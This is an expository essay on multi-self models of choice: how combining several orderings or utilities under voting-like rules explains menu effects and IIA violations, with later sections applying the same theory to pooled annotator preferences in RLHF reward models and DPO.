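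Rosenfeld and colleagues call such a group of selves a triple basis and describe it as the main building block of Ambrus and Rozen's proof. Whether a triple basis exists depends only on the rule. Once we have one for three options, we can use it for any menu. The option that the person chooses from the menu gets the utilities in the chicken column, every other option on the menu gets those in the steak column, and everything not on the menu gets those in the frog's legs column. The group then favours the chosen option on that menu and on any smaller menu that includes that option. On every other menu, all the options tie.

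Scale invariance lets us combine these groups. Under a scale-invariant rule, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number multiplies every score by a common factor, so the choice stays the same. In the example, doubling the utilities quadruples the points. We can therefore scale up one group's utilities until it outweighs another, without disturbing its ties.

To reproduce an arbitrary choice function, we start with one self that ranks first whatever the person takes from the full menu, second whatever they take when that option is missing, and so on. Then we go through the menus from largest to smallest. Whenever the current selves give the wrong choice, we add a group of selves for that menu, scaled up to outweigh the earlier ones. The new group doesn't change the choice from any menu we've checked, because it scores all the options on that menu equally. It may change the choice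 from smaller menus, but we can correct those later.

Whenever the selves give the wrong choice, they select an option that the person takes from some larger menu but not from this one, so each correction corresponds to a violation of IIA. In the working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), Ambrus and Rozen state that under scale invariance, generically "at most five 'reasons' are needed for every 'mistake'". For k violations, 5k + 1 selves are enough, counting the self we started with. The diner has one violation, so the example has six selves.

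This is an upper bound, and some rules need fewer selves. With ten options, every menu could violate IIA except the full menu and the menu that lacks only the option chosen from the full one. That is 1,011 of the 1,013 menus, so the bound can reach 5,056 selves. Kalai and colleagues need only nine orderings for ten options, because they can choose which ordering decides each menu after seeing the choices.

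Ambrus and Rozen conclude that even when a researcher knows exactly how the selves combine, the model typically has "no testable implications without restricting the number of selves". They therefore recommend collecting reliable information about how many selves there are. That information may be easier to get when the selves are separate people, such as the members of a household, than when they are motives within one person.

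Rosenfeld and colleagues built a machine learning system based on this idea, in which 24 scoring functions act as the selves. The functions score options from features such as price and quality, so they can't assign arbitrary utilities, and Ambrus and Rozen's guarantee no longer applies. The table compares the best version of the system with the most accurate method they tested that satisfies IIA, showing the percentage of choices each predicted correctly in data held back from training.

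| Data | Several scoring functions | Best method satisfying IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bookings | 45.4% | 40.3% |
| Hotel bookings | 31.5% | 31.3% |
| News recommendations | 38.0% | 37.7% |

The improvement is large for flights and very small for the other two. About 90% of the gain from adding scoring functions came with the first four, so predicting these choices well took far fewer selves than the theoretical guarantee uses.

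### Selves that only rank the options

Green and Hojman remove the strengths of preference within each self. In their model, each self is a strict ordering with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. This looks like the distribution in a random utility model, but here a weight measures how strongly the person holds a motive, and the rule combines all the orderings every time. The rule may declare a tie. Green and Hojman assume that it satisfies three axioms:

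- **Monotonicity:** If the rule chooses an option, it still chooses it after we move that option up in some of the orderings and keep the order of the others the same.
- **Neutrality:** Relabelling the options relabels the choices in the same way, so no option has a special status.
- **Continuity:** If the rule chooses an option for a sequence of weights that approaches a limit, it also chooses it at the limit, possibly in a tie.

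To illustrate monotonicity, suppose two thirds of the weight is on the ordering xyz (best option first) and one third is on zyx. If we move half the weight on zyx to yzx, y rises from second place to first for that weight, and z stays above x. A monotonic rule that chose y before this change must still choose y.

Green and Hojman's first theorem represents these rules by scores that depend on the menu. For an option a on a menu A with m options, let Q_r(a) be the total weight of the orderings that rank a among the top r options on the menu. The score is

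g_A(a) = H_A(Q₁(a), Q₂(a), …, Q_{m−1}(a)),

where H_A is an increasing function, and the person takes the option with the highest score. H_A can be different for menus of different sizes. If it is linear, the result is a scoring rule, which gives a fixed number of points for each place in an ordering.

A scoring rule can explain how the man divides the dollar. Suppose a selfish ordering, which ranks keeping more money higher, has 60% of the weight, and a fair-minded ordering, which is the reverse, has 40%. With two options, he always follows the selfish ordering. With three, suppose the rule gives 1 point for first place, 0.7 for second and 0 for last. Keeping everything then scores 0.6, keeping 75 cents scores 0.7 and keeping 50 cents scores 0.4, so he compromises and keeps 75 cents.

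The diner's choices have the same structure, with chicken, steak and frog's legs in place of the three amounts. The same weights and points therefore explain his choices, but they imply that a self with 40% of the weight likes frog's legs best. We can't tell from his choices alone whether he has this hidden taste or just learned something about the kitchen from the menu.

The representation theorem seems to have a gap. Green and Hojman claim that neutrality lets a rule depend only on how much weight ranks each option in each place. But the following rule satisfies all three axioms and depends on more than places. It compares each option with every other option on the menu, finds the lowest share of the weight that favours it in any of these comparisons, and chooses the option for which this share is highest. The table gives two sets of weights under which each option has the same share of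 first, second and third places.

| | abc | bca | cab | acb | cba | bac | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | a |
| Second set | 15% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | b |

In the first set, the lowest shares for a, b and c are 40%, 35% and 25%. In the second, they are 40%, 50% and 35%, so the choice changes from a to b. The theorem therefore also seems to need the assumption that only places matter. The rest of the argument uses the formula, so it is safest to read it as applying to rules that satisfy this assumption.

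Their second theorem states that almost every such rule can produce every choice function with suitable weights. A simple case is plurality, which chooses the option with the most first-place weight among those on the menu. With three options, there are only four kinds of choice function, ignoring how the options are labelled, and the table gives weights that produce each one.

| Choices from pairs | Choice from all three | Weights |
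|---|---|---|
| a over b, b over c, a over c | a | 100% abc |
| The same | b | 30% abc, 30% cab, 40% bac |
| The same | c | 30% abc, 30% bac, 40% cab |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | a | 34% abc, 33% bca, 33% cab |

In the third row, the person chooses c from the full menu but rejects it when it is paired with either a or b. Most of the weight is on orderings that rank c last, but some of these put a first and others put b first. Relabelling the options in these examples gives all 24 choice functions, so three orderings are enough to explain any choices from three options under plurality.

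To prove the theorem for more options, Green and Hojman start with equal weights on all n! orderings. By neutrality, this produces a tie on every menu. They then ask whether small changes in the weights can break all the ties in any desired way. A menu with m options has m − 1 independent score differences, so there are (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 across all menus. The weights must add up to 1, so n! − 1 of them can change freely. With three options there are five differences and five free weights, with four there are 17 differences and 23 free weights, and with ten there are 4,097 differences and more than 3.6 million free weights.

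Having enough weights isn't sufficient, because a rule might link the differences so that we can't change them independently. If no such rule exists, we can make any option on each menu win by a small margin. The weights don't have to be exact, since small enough changes to them don't change any of the winners.

"Almost every" needs a special definition here. In a plane, almost every point lies off a particular line because the line has zero area. But the possible functions H_A form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no equivalent of area that we could use in the same way. Green and Hojman therefore use prevalence. Roughly, a set of rules is negligible if there is some probability distribution under which the set, and every shifted copy of it, has probability zero. A property is generic, or prevalent, if the rules without it form a negligible set. In a finite-dimensional space, this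 agrees with the usual definition based on volume.

The mathematician Donald Saari had already proved that almost every scoring rule can produce every choice function. Green and Hojman use this result to show that the exceptions are also negligible in the larger space of monotonic rules. They still include a popular voting rule, the Borda count, in which each place is worth a fixed number of points more than the place below it.

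Green and Hojman acknowledge that choice data alone can't reject their model, but suggest this may be a strength. Experiments have found examples of all four kinds of choice from three options, although the pattern in the third row of the table seems to be harder to find. A model that ruled any of them out would therefore be wrong about some people. The argument is weaker for larger sets of options, which allow an enormous number of patterns and, as they note, have been the subject of few systematic experiments.

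## Which limits on the selves or the rule leave choices unexplained?

A group of selves can explain any choice function if the modeller may add as many selves as necessary and give them any preferences. Most researchers who use such models assume a particular rule, only two motives, or motives that apply in a fixed order, and each of these assumptions leaves some choices unexplained.

The 24 choice functions for three options show which choices each assumption leaves unexplained. Six follow an ordering, six have a cycle in the pairwise choices, and in the other 12 the pairwise choices follow an ordering but the person doesn't choose the top option from the full menu. In six of these 12, the person takes the middle option, as the diner does with steak, which Green and Hojman call second-place choice. In the other six, the person takes the bottom option, which they call third-place choice.

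### Rules that ignore the rest of the menu

Adding the selves' utilities with fixed weights gives another utility function, so a thousand selves can explain only the same six choice functions as one self. Multiplying the utilities or judging each option by its lowest utility has the same result, because every such rule still gives each option a single number.

Bagging and boosting, two standard machine learning methods, combine many weak predictors into a stronger one by adding up their scores with fixed weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that if each predictor scores the options separately, the combination can't violate IIA either.

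### The Borda count

Scoring rules avoid this problem because an option's rank depends on what else is on the menu. But the Borda count, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, can't produce third-place choices, whatever the selves prefer.

Each ordering gives option a one point for every option it ranks below a. So a's score is the share of the weight that favours a over b, plus the share that favours a over c. If a loses to both in pairs, each share is less than 1/2 and a's score is less than 1. But each ordering gives out three points in total, so the average score of the three options is 1, and at least one of the others must score more than a.

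Plurality, which counts only first places, has no such limit. Suppose there are seven equally strong selves. Three rank the options abc, two rank them bca and two rank them cba. Plurality chooses a from the full menu, because a has three first places and the others have two each. But four selves rank a last, so a loses to b and to c when the menu is just the pair. The Borda count would choose b from the full menu, with 9 points against 6 for each of the others.

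In fact, the Borda count is the only scoring rule for three options that excludes third-place choices. Suppose a rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for last, so that s = 1/2 is the Borda count. If s is less than 1/2, let slightly under half of the selves rank a first and the rest rank it last, with b and c sharing the other places equally. Then a scores almost 1/2, while b and c score about 1/4 + s/2 each, which is less. If s is more than 1/2, let almost all of the selves rank a second, with b first for half of them and c first for the other half, and let the few remaining selves rank a last. Then a scores almost s, and b and c score about 1/2 each. In both cases a narrowly loses each pair but wins from the full menu. (A slightly uneven split breaks the tie between b and c.)

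This agrees with Saari's result about scoring rules. As Green and Hojman describe it, the rules that can't produce every choice function form a lower-dimensional set, like isolated points on a line.

The Borda count is an exception because the pairwise shares determine its scores on every larger menu. The proof that a rule can produce every choice function relies on changing the score differences independently, which is impossible here. With three options, the five differences depend on only three pairwise shares, and with ten options, 4,097 differences depend on 45 shares. The points where two options tie on some menu form 11,520 flat surfaces in the 45-dimensional space of shares. These surfaces divide the space into at most 10¹²⁵ regions, each giving one choice function. There are more than 10⁶⁸⁹ choice functions for ten options, so the Borda count leaves nearly all of them unexplained.

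Green and Hojman also derive a weaker limit for any rule whose scores increase with an option's pairwise shares. If one option on a menu beats every other in pairs and another loses to every other, such a rule never chooses the loser, because the winner's shares are all above 1/2 and the loser's are all below it. But if no option beats every other, such a rule may choose the loser. Suppose that the orderings abc, bca and cab have equal weight, and that 45% of the selves with each ordering rank a fourth option, d, first and the rest rank it last. Then d loses every pair by 45% to 55%, while a, b and c each lose one pair by a third to two thirds. A rule that scores each option by its lowest pairwise share chooses d, but the Borda count doesn't.

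### Two selves

Many models have only two selves. If both are orderings and one has more weight, the self with more weight decides every choice between two options under any of Green and Hojman's rules, so these choices can't form a cycle.

It is also impossible to choose the option that the heavier ordering ranks third. If that ordering is abc, a has more than half of the weight in first place alone, while c has less than half in first and second place combined. Any rule that scores options only by their places, and gives better places higher scores, must score a above c.

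Two selves can still produce second-place choices, such as the compromise by the man dividing a dollar. His two orderings are exact opposites, so if first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, he compromises whenever second place is worth more than the weight of the heavier ordering. Under the Borda count, second place is worth half as much as first, so he would never compromise.

However, the Borda count can explain the diner's choices with two selves if their rankings aren't exact opposites. Suppose one self has 55% of the weight and ranks chicken first, steak second and frog's legs third, while the other has 45% and ranks steak first, frog's legs second and chicken third. Chicken beats each of the other dishes when only two are offered, but on the full menu steak wins with 1.45 points, against 1.1 for chicken and 0.45 for frog's legs. Under plurality, two selves can't explain any violation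 of IIA, because the favourite of the self with more weight always wins.

*Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) treats the two selves as equals who bargain. Each self gives an option one point for every option on the menu that it likes less. The person then accepts the option whose lower score of the two is highest, or both options if two tie. We can also think of each self as first insisting on its favourite, then accepting its top two, then its top three, until the selves have an acceptable option in common.

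For example, suppose flat A is near better schools and flat B is closer to work. With only these two available, each flat gets 0 from one of the selves, so the person would accept either. Then flat C becomes available, with the worst schools of the three and a commute longer than B's but shorter than A's.

| Flat | Score for commute | Score for schools | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
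| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B is now the only choice because it is better than C on both commute and schools, and A isn't. This is the attraction effect. If C instead had the shortest commute and the worst schools, B would score 1 on each and win as a compromise.

De Clippel and Eliaz prove that two such selves exist if and only if a record of acceptable options meets eight conditions. One condition is that a person who accepts only x from the pair {x, y} never accepts y from a larger menu that includes x, because both selves must prefer x. The diner breaks this condition by choosing chicken over steak and then steak from the full menu. The model therefore can't explain his choices, although it can explain the attraction and compromise effects when the person was undecided to begin with.

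With three options, a person can accept one or both from each pair and any of seven combinations from the full menu, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible records. The model explains 21 of them, one for each pair of orderings the two selves could have, ignoring which self has which.

With four options, the compromises must also be consistent with one another. Suppose the person would accept either option from any pair, but takes only b from {a, b, c} and only d from every other menu of three or more. The first choice requires b to lie between a and c. The others require d to lie between a and b, and between b and c. No arrangement of the four options meets all three conditions.

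These conditions require the attraction effect. If someone would accept either of two options, adding a third that is worse than only one of them must make the person always choose the one it is worse than. The average effect in *Attraction to similar options* was only two percentage points, so the model describes that behaviour poorly unless we add a lot of noise.

Even when the model fits, the choices may not determine both selves' orderings. Suppose both selves rank a and b above c and d, but disagree about the order of a and b and the order of c and d. We can't tell from the choices whether the self that prefers a to b also prefers c to d. These two possibilities were also indistinguishable as random utility models.

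### Selves that agree about something

We can also limit what the selves want. Green and Hojman consider options with attributes that everyone wants more of, such as a car's safety and fuel economy. If every self prefers a car that is better in these respects and equal in all others, a typical rule never chooses the worse car when the better one is available.

A single comparison on which all the selves agree can rule out most choice functions. Simonson and Tversky offered people $6, a nice pen and a less attractive pen. Suppose every self prefers the nice pen to the other pen. This leaves three orderings, with the money first, second or last.

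Every self prefers the nice pen to the less attractive one, so any self that ranks the less attractive pen above the money also ranks the nice pen above the money. If the less attractive pen beats the money, the nice pen must therefore beat it too, which rules out a cycle. If the nice pen beats the money, it also wins from the full menu, because selves with more than half of the total weight rank it first and no self ranks it last. Only four of the 24 choice functions remain. Three follow an ordering. In the fourth, the person chooses the money when it is paired with either pen, but chooses the nice pen when all three options are available.

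These selves can therefore produce only one violation of IIA, the attraction effect. They can't explain why 2% of people took the less attractive pen when the nice one was also on offer.

### One criterion after another

Manzini and Mariotti's *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007) studies a person who applies criteria in a fixed order, which is the same for every menu. The first criterion removes some options, the second removes some of those that remain, and so on until one is left. A criterion need not compare every pair of options.

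Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, recounts an example of an arbitrator who must choose among a, b and c. Everyone involved is better off with c than with a, but a seems fairer than b, and b seems fairer than c. The arbitrator first removes any option that is worse for everyone than another on the menu, and then picks the fairest of the rest. When offered two options at a time, the arbitrator therefore chooses c over a, a over b, and b over c, which is a cycle. When offered all three, the arbitrator removes a and then chooses b.

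An arbitrator can choose this way even when each criterion is consistent. Fairness can rank a first, b second and c last, because the first step removes a before fairness can favour it over c. Horan studies this stricter version of the model, in which both criteria must be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked.

Manzini and Mariotti show that two criteria, applied in order, can explain the choices from all menus if and only if the choices satisfy two conditions. The first, Expansion, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the combined menu. If x is chosen from both menus, no option on either can remove it in the first step. Any other option that survives the first step on the combined menu also survives it on one of the smaller menus, so it can't remove x in the second step either.

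The second condition is a weakened form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, switches to coffee when juice is also available, and switches back to tea when water is added. Two criteria can't explain this. Since tea beats coffee in a pair, coffee can win when juice is added only if juice eliminates tea in the first step. Juice is still available after water is added, so it would eliminate tea again.

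The diner violates Expansion, because he chooses chicken over steak and over frog's legs but steak from all three. Adding more criteria can't explain these choices. For each of the other dishes, the first criterion that ranks it against chicken must put chicken higher, or chicken would lose that pair. On the full menu, each rival is eliminated before any later criterion that ranks it above chicken applies, so chicken would be chosen instead of steak. A fixed sequence of any length therefore leaves all second-place and third-place choices unexplained.

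The table shows which kinds of choice each family can explain with three options. Each "yes" stands for six of the 24 choice functions.

| Family | Ordering | Second place | Third place | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with fixed weights, any number of selves | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two unequal selves, any scoring rule except plurality | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Criteria in a fixed order | Yes | No | No | Yes |
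| Borda count, any number of selves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plurality, three selves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two selves and a sequence of criteria each explain 12 choice functions, but the only ones they share are the six that follow an ordering. A psychologist who thinks someone is torn between two motives could therefore look for cycles, and one who thinks the person uses a checklist could look for compromises.

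### Finding the fewest orderings

Kalai and colleagues' model is testable only when we limit the number of orderings. The smallest number of orderings that explains a record of choices can be very hard to calculate.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that the problem is NP-complete when the record may contain any collection of menus. No known fast method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

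The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete. Suppose a host wants to divide some guests into as few groups as possible, so that everyone in a group knows everyone else in it. For each guest, we write down a menu containing that guest and everyone the guest doesn't know, and we record the guest as the choice. If Ann and Bob are strangers, both appear on both of their menus. Ann is chosen from one and Bob from the other, so no single ordering explains both choices. But if a group of guests all know one another, none of them appears on another's menu, and an ordering with the whole group at the top explains all their choices. The minimum number of orderings needed to explain the record therefore equals the minimum number of groups, so a fast way to find the first number would also solve the host's problem.

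Having a single choice from every menu helps less than the growth rate suggests. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the time needed then grows faster than any fixed power of the record's length, but much more slowly than exponentially. However, the record is very long, and Demuynck objects that 15 options already require more than 32,000 menus. For n options, the method tries every list of up to n − 2 orderings, which for ten options includes about 3 × 10⁵² lists of eight.

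Choices that satisfy Expansion can be easier to explain. We can combine all the menus from which a person takes a particular option into one large menu, and the person will take the same option from it. An ordering that explains the choice from the large menu also explains the choices from the smaller ones. With ten options, we then need to explain at most ten menus instead of 1,013.

Demuynck proves that, without such structure, it is NP-complete to decide whether even two orderings can explain an arbitrary record, whereas checking for one is quick. For fixed sequences, the problem is NP-complete with three criteria, even if the person always takes exactly one option. These are worst-case results, and many real records may be easier. Demuynck therefore translates both models into integer programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no variables. This method can solve many cases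 of moderate size.

### Learning the selves from data

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the exact problem by looking for selves that predict choices well, even if they don't explain all of them. In their model, self i gives option x a score fᵢ(x), which is a weighted sum of features such as price. The total score of x on menu S is

the sum over the selves of w(Sᵢ) μ(fᵢ(x) − r(Sᵢ)),

where Sᵢ is the list of self i's scores for everything on the menu. The function r sets a reference point, so that each self judges an option as a gain or a loss relative to the menu. The function μ makes losses count for more than equal gains and flattens out for large differences. Finally, w decides how much influence the self has on this menu.

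All the selves share the same w, r and μ, which the system learns along with the scores. If w and r did not depend on the menu, each option would have the same total on every menu, and the model would satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The earlier rule, which gives a self more influence when its utilities are further apart, is the special case where w is the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

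The flight, hotel and news data came from Amadeus, Expedia and Outbrain. For the main comparison, Rosenfeld and colleagues used menus of up to 10 options, or 12 for news. They sampled 10,000 choices for each trial, held back a quarter for testing, and averaged the results over ten trials. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly by a simpler version of their system, the Luce model, and Deep Sets, a neural network designed to approximate any way choices could depend on the menu.

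| Model | Flights | Hotels | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce model | 38.4% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| Deep Sets | 40.4% | 29.9% | 37.5% |
| Several selves, simpler version | 45.3% | 31.5% | 37.0% |

Deep Sets had about 20 times as many parameters as the model with several selves, but it predicted worse for flights and hotels. It was also slightly less accurate than the Luce model for hotels and news. A family of models that can fit almost any menu effect can also fit accidents in the training data, and the limits on the selves seem to have prevented some of this. But the simpler version did worst of the three on news, by a margin not much larger than the sampling error, although Rosenfeld and colleagues claim that their approach beats the alternatives in all settings.

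For flights, predictions were most accurate when both the reference point and the influence of each self depended on the menu. Always predicting the cheapest flight was right 36.4% of the time, and the Luce model improved on this baseline by 2.0 percentage points. Letting only the reference point depend on the menu improved on the baseline by 3.2 points, letting only the influence of each self depend on it by 3.5, and the best version, which used both, by 9.0.

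To find out where the gains came from, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how often a model's prediction changed when they removed an option it hadn't predicted. This never happens with the Luce model, but Deep Sets changed its predictions very often, even on menus where the Luce model was already right. The model with several selves changed its predictions less often on those menus and more often on the ones the Luce model got wrong.

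As the researchers added selves, the model's predictions changed more often and its accuracy rose, though with diminishing returns. Their theory suggests a reason. With 5k + 1 selves, the model can divide the menus into k + 1 groups and use a different scoring function for each, as long as it can use the selves to distinguish the groups. The first few groups can cover the most common violations of IIA, leaving only rarer ones for additional selves to cover.

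## What happens when many people's comparisons are pooled into one reward?

The selves in the last two sections were motives within one person, but the same mathematics applies when they are different people. Developers of language models routinely combine many people's preferences into a single reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. First, developers train a language model to imitate good answers. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

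If r(y) is the score of response y and π₀(y) is the first-stage model's probability of giving it, the best policy under this penalty is

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the language model nearly always gives the response with the highest score.

Reward model training does not use information about who made each comparison. Dong and colleagues describe each annotator as following a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. Training then fits one reward to the pooled frequency p(y, z), the chance of preferring y to z averaged over all annotators.

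### Inconsistencies that no annotator has

The advisor's three orderings on Monday, Wednesday and Friday could instead belong to three annotators. Each annotator would rank the responses consistently, but pooling their comparisons would still give the 2/3 cycle. This is a Condorcet cycle, a cycle in majority preferences. Noise weakens the cycle but doesn't remove it. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with adjacent ranks two units of utility apart, each majority in the cycle falls from 2/3 to 59%.

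Pooled comparisons can also violate the Bradley–Terry model when all annotators broadly agree. Suppose half the annotators see a clear difference between a and b but none between b and c, and the other half see a clear difference between b and c but none between a and b.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second half | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Pooled | 70% | 70% | 90% |

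Each half fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the pooled frequencies don't. Under the model, if 70% prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, then 84% should prefer a to c. Nobody prefers c to b or b to a, so there is no cycle. Any sensible reward would rank the responses correctly but get the strength of some preferences wrong.

### The fitted reward counts wins

Training returns a reward even when no reward fits the pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count, with the annotators as the voters instead of the selves.

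To see why, write F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that the model predicts a frequency of F(r(y) − r(z)) for y over z. If the model predicts too few wins for y in total, raising r(y) a little improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering r(y) does. At the best fit, therefore, every response y satisfies

the sum of F(r(y) − r(z)) over all z = the sum of p(y, z) over all z.

The right side is y's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. The left side is larger for responses with a higher reward, so ranking responses by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

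*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which this ranking looks wrong. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best. The table compares the actual frequencies with those of the fitted model, assuming people compare every pair equally often.

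| | Red over blue | Red over green | Blue over green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| Fitted | 58% | 82% | 78% |

The model matches each colour's total number of wins, but it predicts that most people prefer red to blue, when most prefer blue. Everybody prefers red to green, and the model can't give red a high enough reward to reflect that without also placing it above blue.

The result depends on how developers sample the pairs. If they draw both responses independently from the same distribution, the fitted reward ranks each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. If red and blue are drawn equally often and green less than half as often as either, blue ranks first. Green's frequency in the sample determines whether red or blue ranks first, even though people's preferences stay the same and green is never close to ranking first.

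The argument also holds only if the reward model can give any response any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that no rule based on a linear reward can always produce the Borda ranking. For example, if the reward is a weight multiplied by the length of a response, a response of medium length can never come first, however many comparisons it wins.

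Xiao and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why RLHF still seems to work. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. Part of this follows from the Borda count, which, with one label per pair, is just the number of comparisons a response won. A response that won all of its comparisons has the highest possible count, so it must come first.

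But one person's label may not match the majority's preference. In the colour example, a randomly chosen person would label red as better than blue 40% of the time. A reward model also generalises between similar prompts and responses, so it presumably averages over many people's labels even if each pair has only one. Collecting one label per pair may therefore prevent fewer conflicts in practice than the result suggests.

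### How likely are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study the probability that pooled preferences contain a Condorcet cycle. According to Dong and colleagues, the paper shows that this probability approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows.

However, adding annotators isn't enough to make a majority cycle almost certain. Suppose there are three responses and each annotator is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. As the pool grows, the chance of a cycle settles at about 8.8%. It approaches 100% only if the number of responses grows too. We can divide the responses into separate groups of three, and because the rankings are completely random, the order within one group is independent of the order within another. Each group therefore has a separate 8.8% chance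 of a cycle. With 99 responses there are 33 groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 95%.

The chance of a cycle depends as much on how random the rankings are as on the number of responses. If 60% of a large population shared one ranking, the majority would follow that ranking on every pair, and the chance of a cycle would fall towards zero as the pool grew. Real annotators probably fall between random rankings and this level of agreement, since they agree that some answers are wrong or rude but disagree about style and politics.

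Completely random rankings also produce weak cycles. With 10,000 annotators, a typical majority is about 50.5%. A reward model that scored all the responses equally would predict a 50% split on each comparison, which is almost exactly right. A cycle can therefore be nearly certain to exist and still cause very little prediction error.

### Richer representations

We therefore need to know whether inconsistencies exist and how much accuracy a reward model loses to them. Dong and colleagues analyse this loss for the usual design of reward models, in which a language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small scoring function turns the embedding into a reward. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward.

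Training minimises cross-entropy, and the lowest possible cross-entropy belongs to a predictor that knows every pooled frequency p. The reward model's excess loss is how far it falls short of that predictor. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart, and let q be the frequency that the reward predicts. Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q).

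Here D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the penalty for predicting q when the true frequency is p. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information the embedding discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single reward fits what remains. The split is exact because the reward has to make the same prediction for every pair in a group that the embedding can't separate, so only the group's average frequency matters for the second term.

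They illustrate the split with three responses whose pooled frequencies form the 2/3 cycle. Two yes-or-no features describe the responses. The first response has only the first feature, the second only the second, and the third both. The table gives the losses for the best reward, averaged over comparisons between different responses.

| Features in the embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
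|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| The first | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With no features, all three responses look the same, so the pooled frequency between any two is 50%, which a constant reward predicts perfectly. The first feature alone doesn't separate the first and third responses. One of them usually beats the second response and the other usually loses to it, so the average is again 50%. Both features together separate all three responses and reveal the cycle, but the best reward for a perfectly symmetrical cycle is still a constant. A richer embedding therefore turns embedding loss into agreement cost without changing the total.

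Dong and colleagues then ask how large the agreement cost must be. For any three responses, let C be the sum of the log odds around the cycle. The reward's own differences always sum to zero, so its errors on the three pairs must sum to C, and their squares must sum to at least C²/3. Turning squared errors into cross-entropy and averaging over random triples gives

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × the average of κC²,

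where κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs. They also give an upper bound, which says that some reward has an agreement cost of at most one eighth of the mean squared log odds that no reward can fit. For the 2/3 cycle with both features, on the scale of the table, the two bounds are 0.018 and 0.060. The true cost of 0.057 is close to the upper one.

Their main theorem restates the lower bound in terms of Condorcet cycles. Let e be the mean squared difference between p and p̃. Let P be the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, with each cycle weighted by κ. Then

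excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

If we enrich an embedding step by step, keeping distinct the responses it could already tell apart, the error e never rises. Dong and colleagues also prove that P is at least P* − 3e/δ², where P* depends on how common cycles with a margin of 2δ are in the full pooled frequencies. This lower bound rises as e falls. They conclude that the best embedding has an intermediate size that depends on the data.

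The theorem doesn't establish this conclusion. A lower bound on the loss can rise while the loss itself falls, and here the best possible loss can't rise if the scoring function is flexible enough, because it can ignore the finer embedding's extra information and reproduce any reward built on the coarse one. A richer embedding may do worse in practice because of too little data or because training stops early, but these problems are separate from cycles. The theorem does show that, when strong cycles are common, no embedding can reduce the loss below a certain level.

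The theorem also covers only rewards whose predictions are no further from 50% than the frequencies they are fitted to. The best reward can violate this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. In the colour example, 60% of people prefer blue to green, but the fitted model predicts 78%.

### Leaving out the reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO solves the formula for the best policy for the reward, which gives

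r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

Developers can then substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels, and train the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO makes training simpler, but it still gives each response a single number, so the differences between these numbers sum to zero around any cycle. Dong and colleagues show that the same split into embedding loss and agreement cost applies.

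Dong and colleagues also consider training in rounds. In each round, the developer fits an embedding and a reward, then shifts the distribution towards responses with higher rewards by multiplying each response's probability by exp(βr(y)) and rescaling. A larger β means a larger shift. They prove that the embedding error rises if the pairs it affects most also gain probability, and that the same holds for the frequency of cycles. Nothing in the procedure prevents either increase. They also prove that the process can only settle once every remaining response has the same reward.

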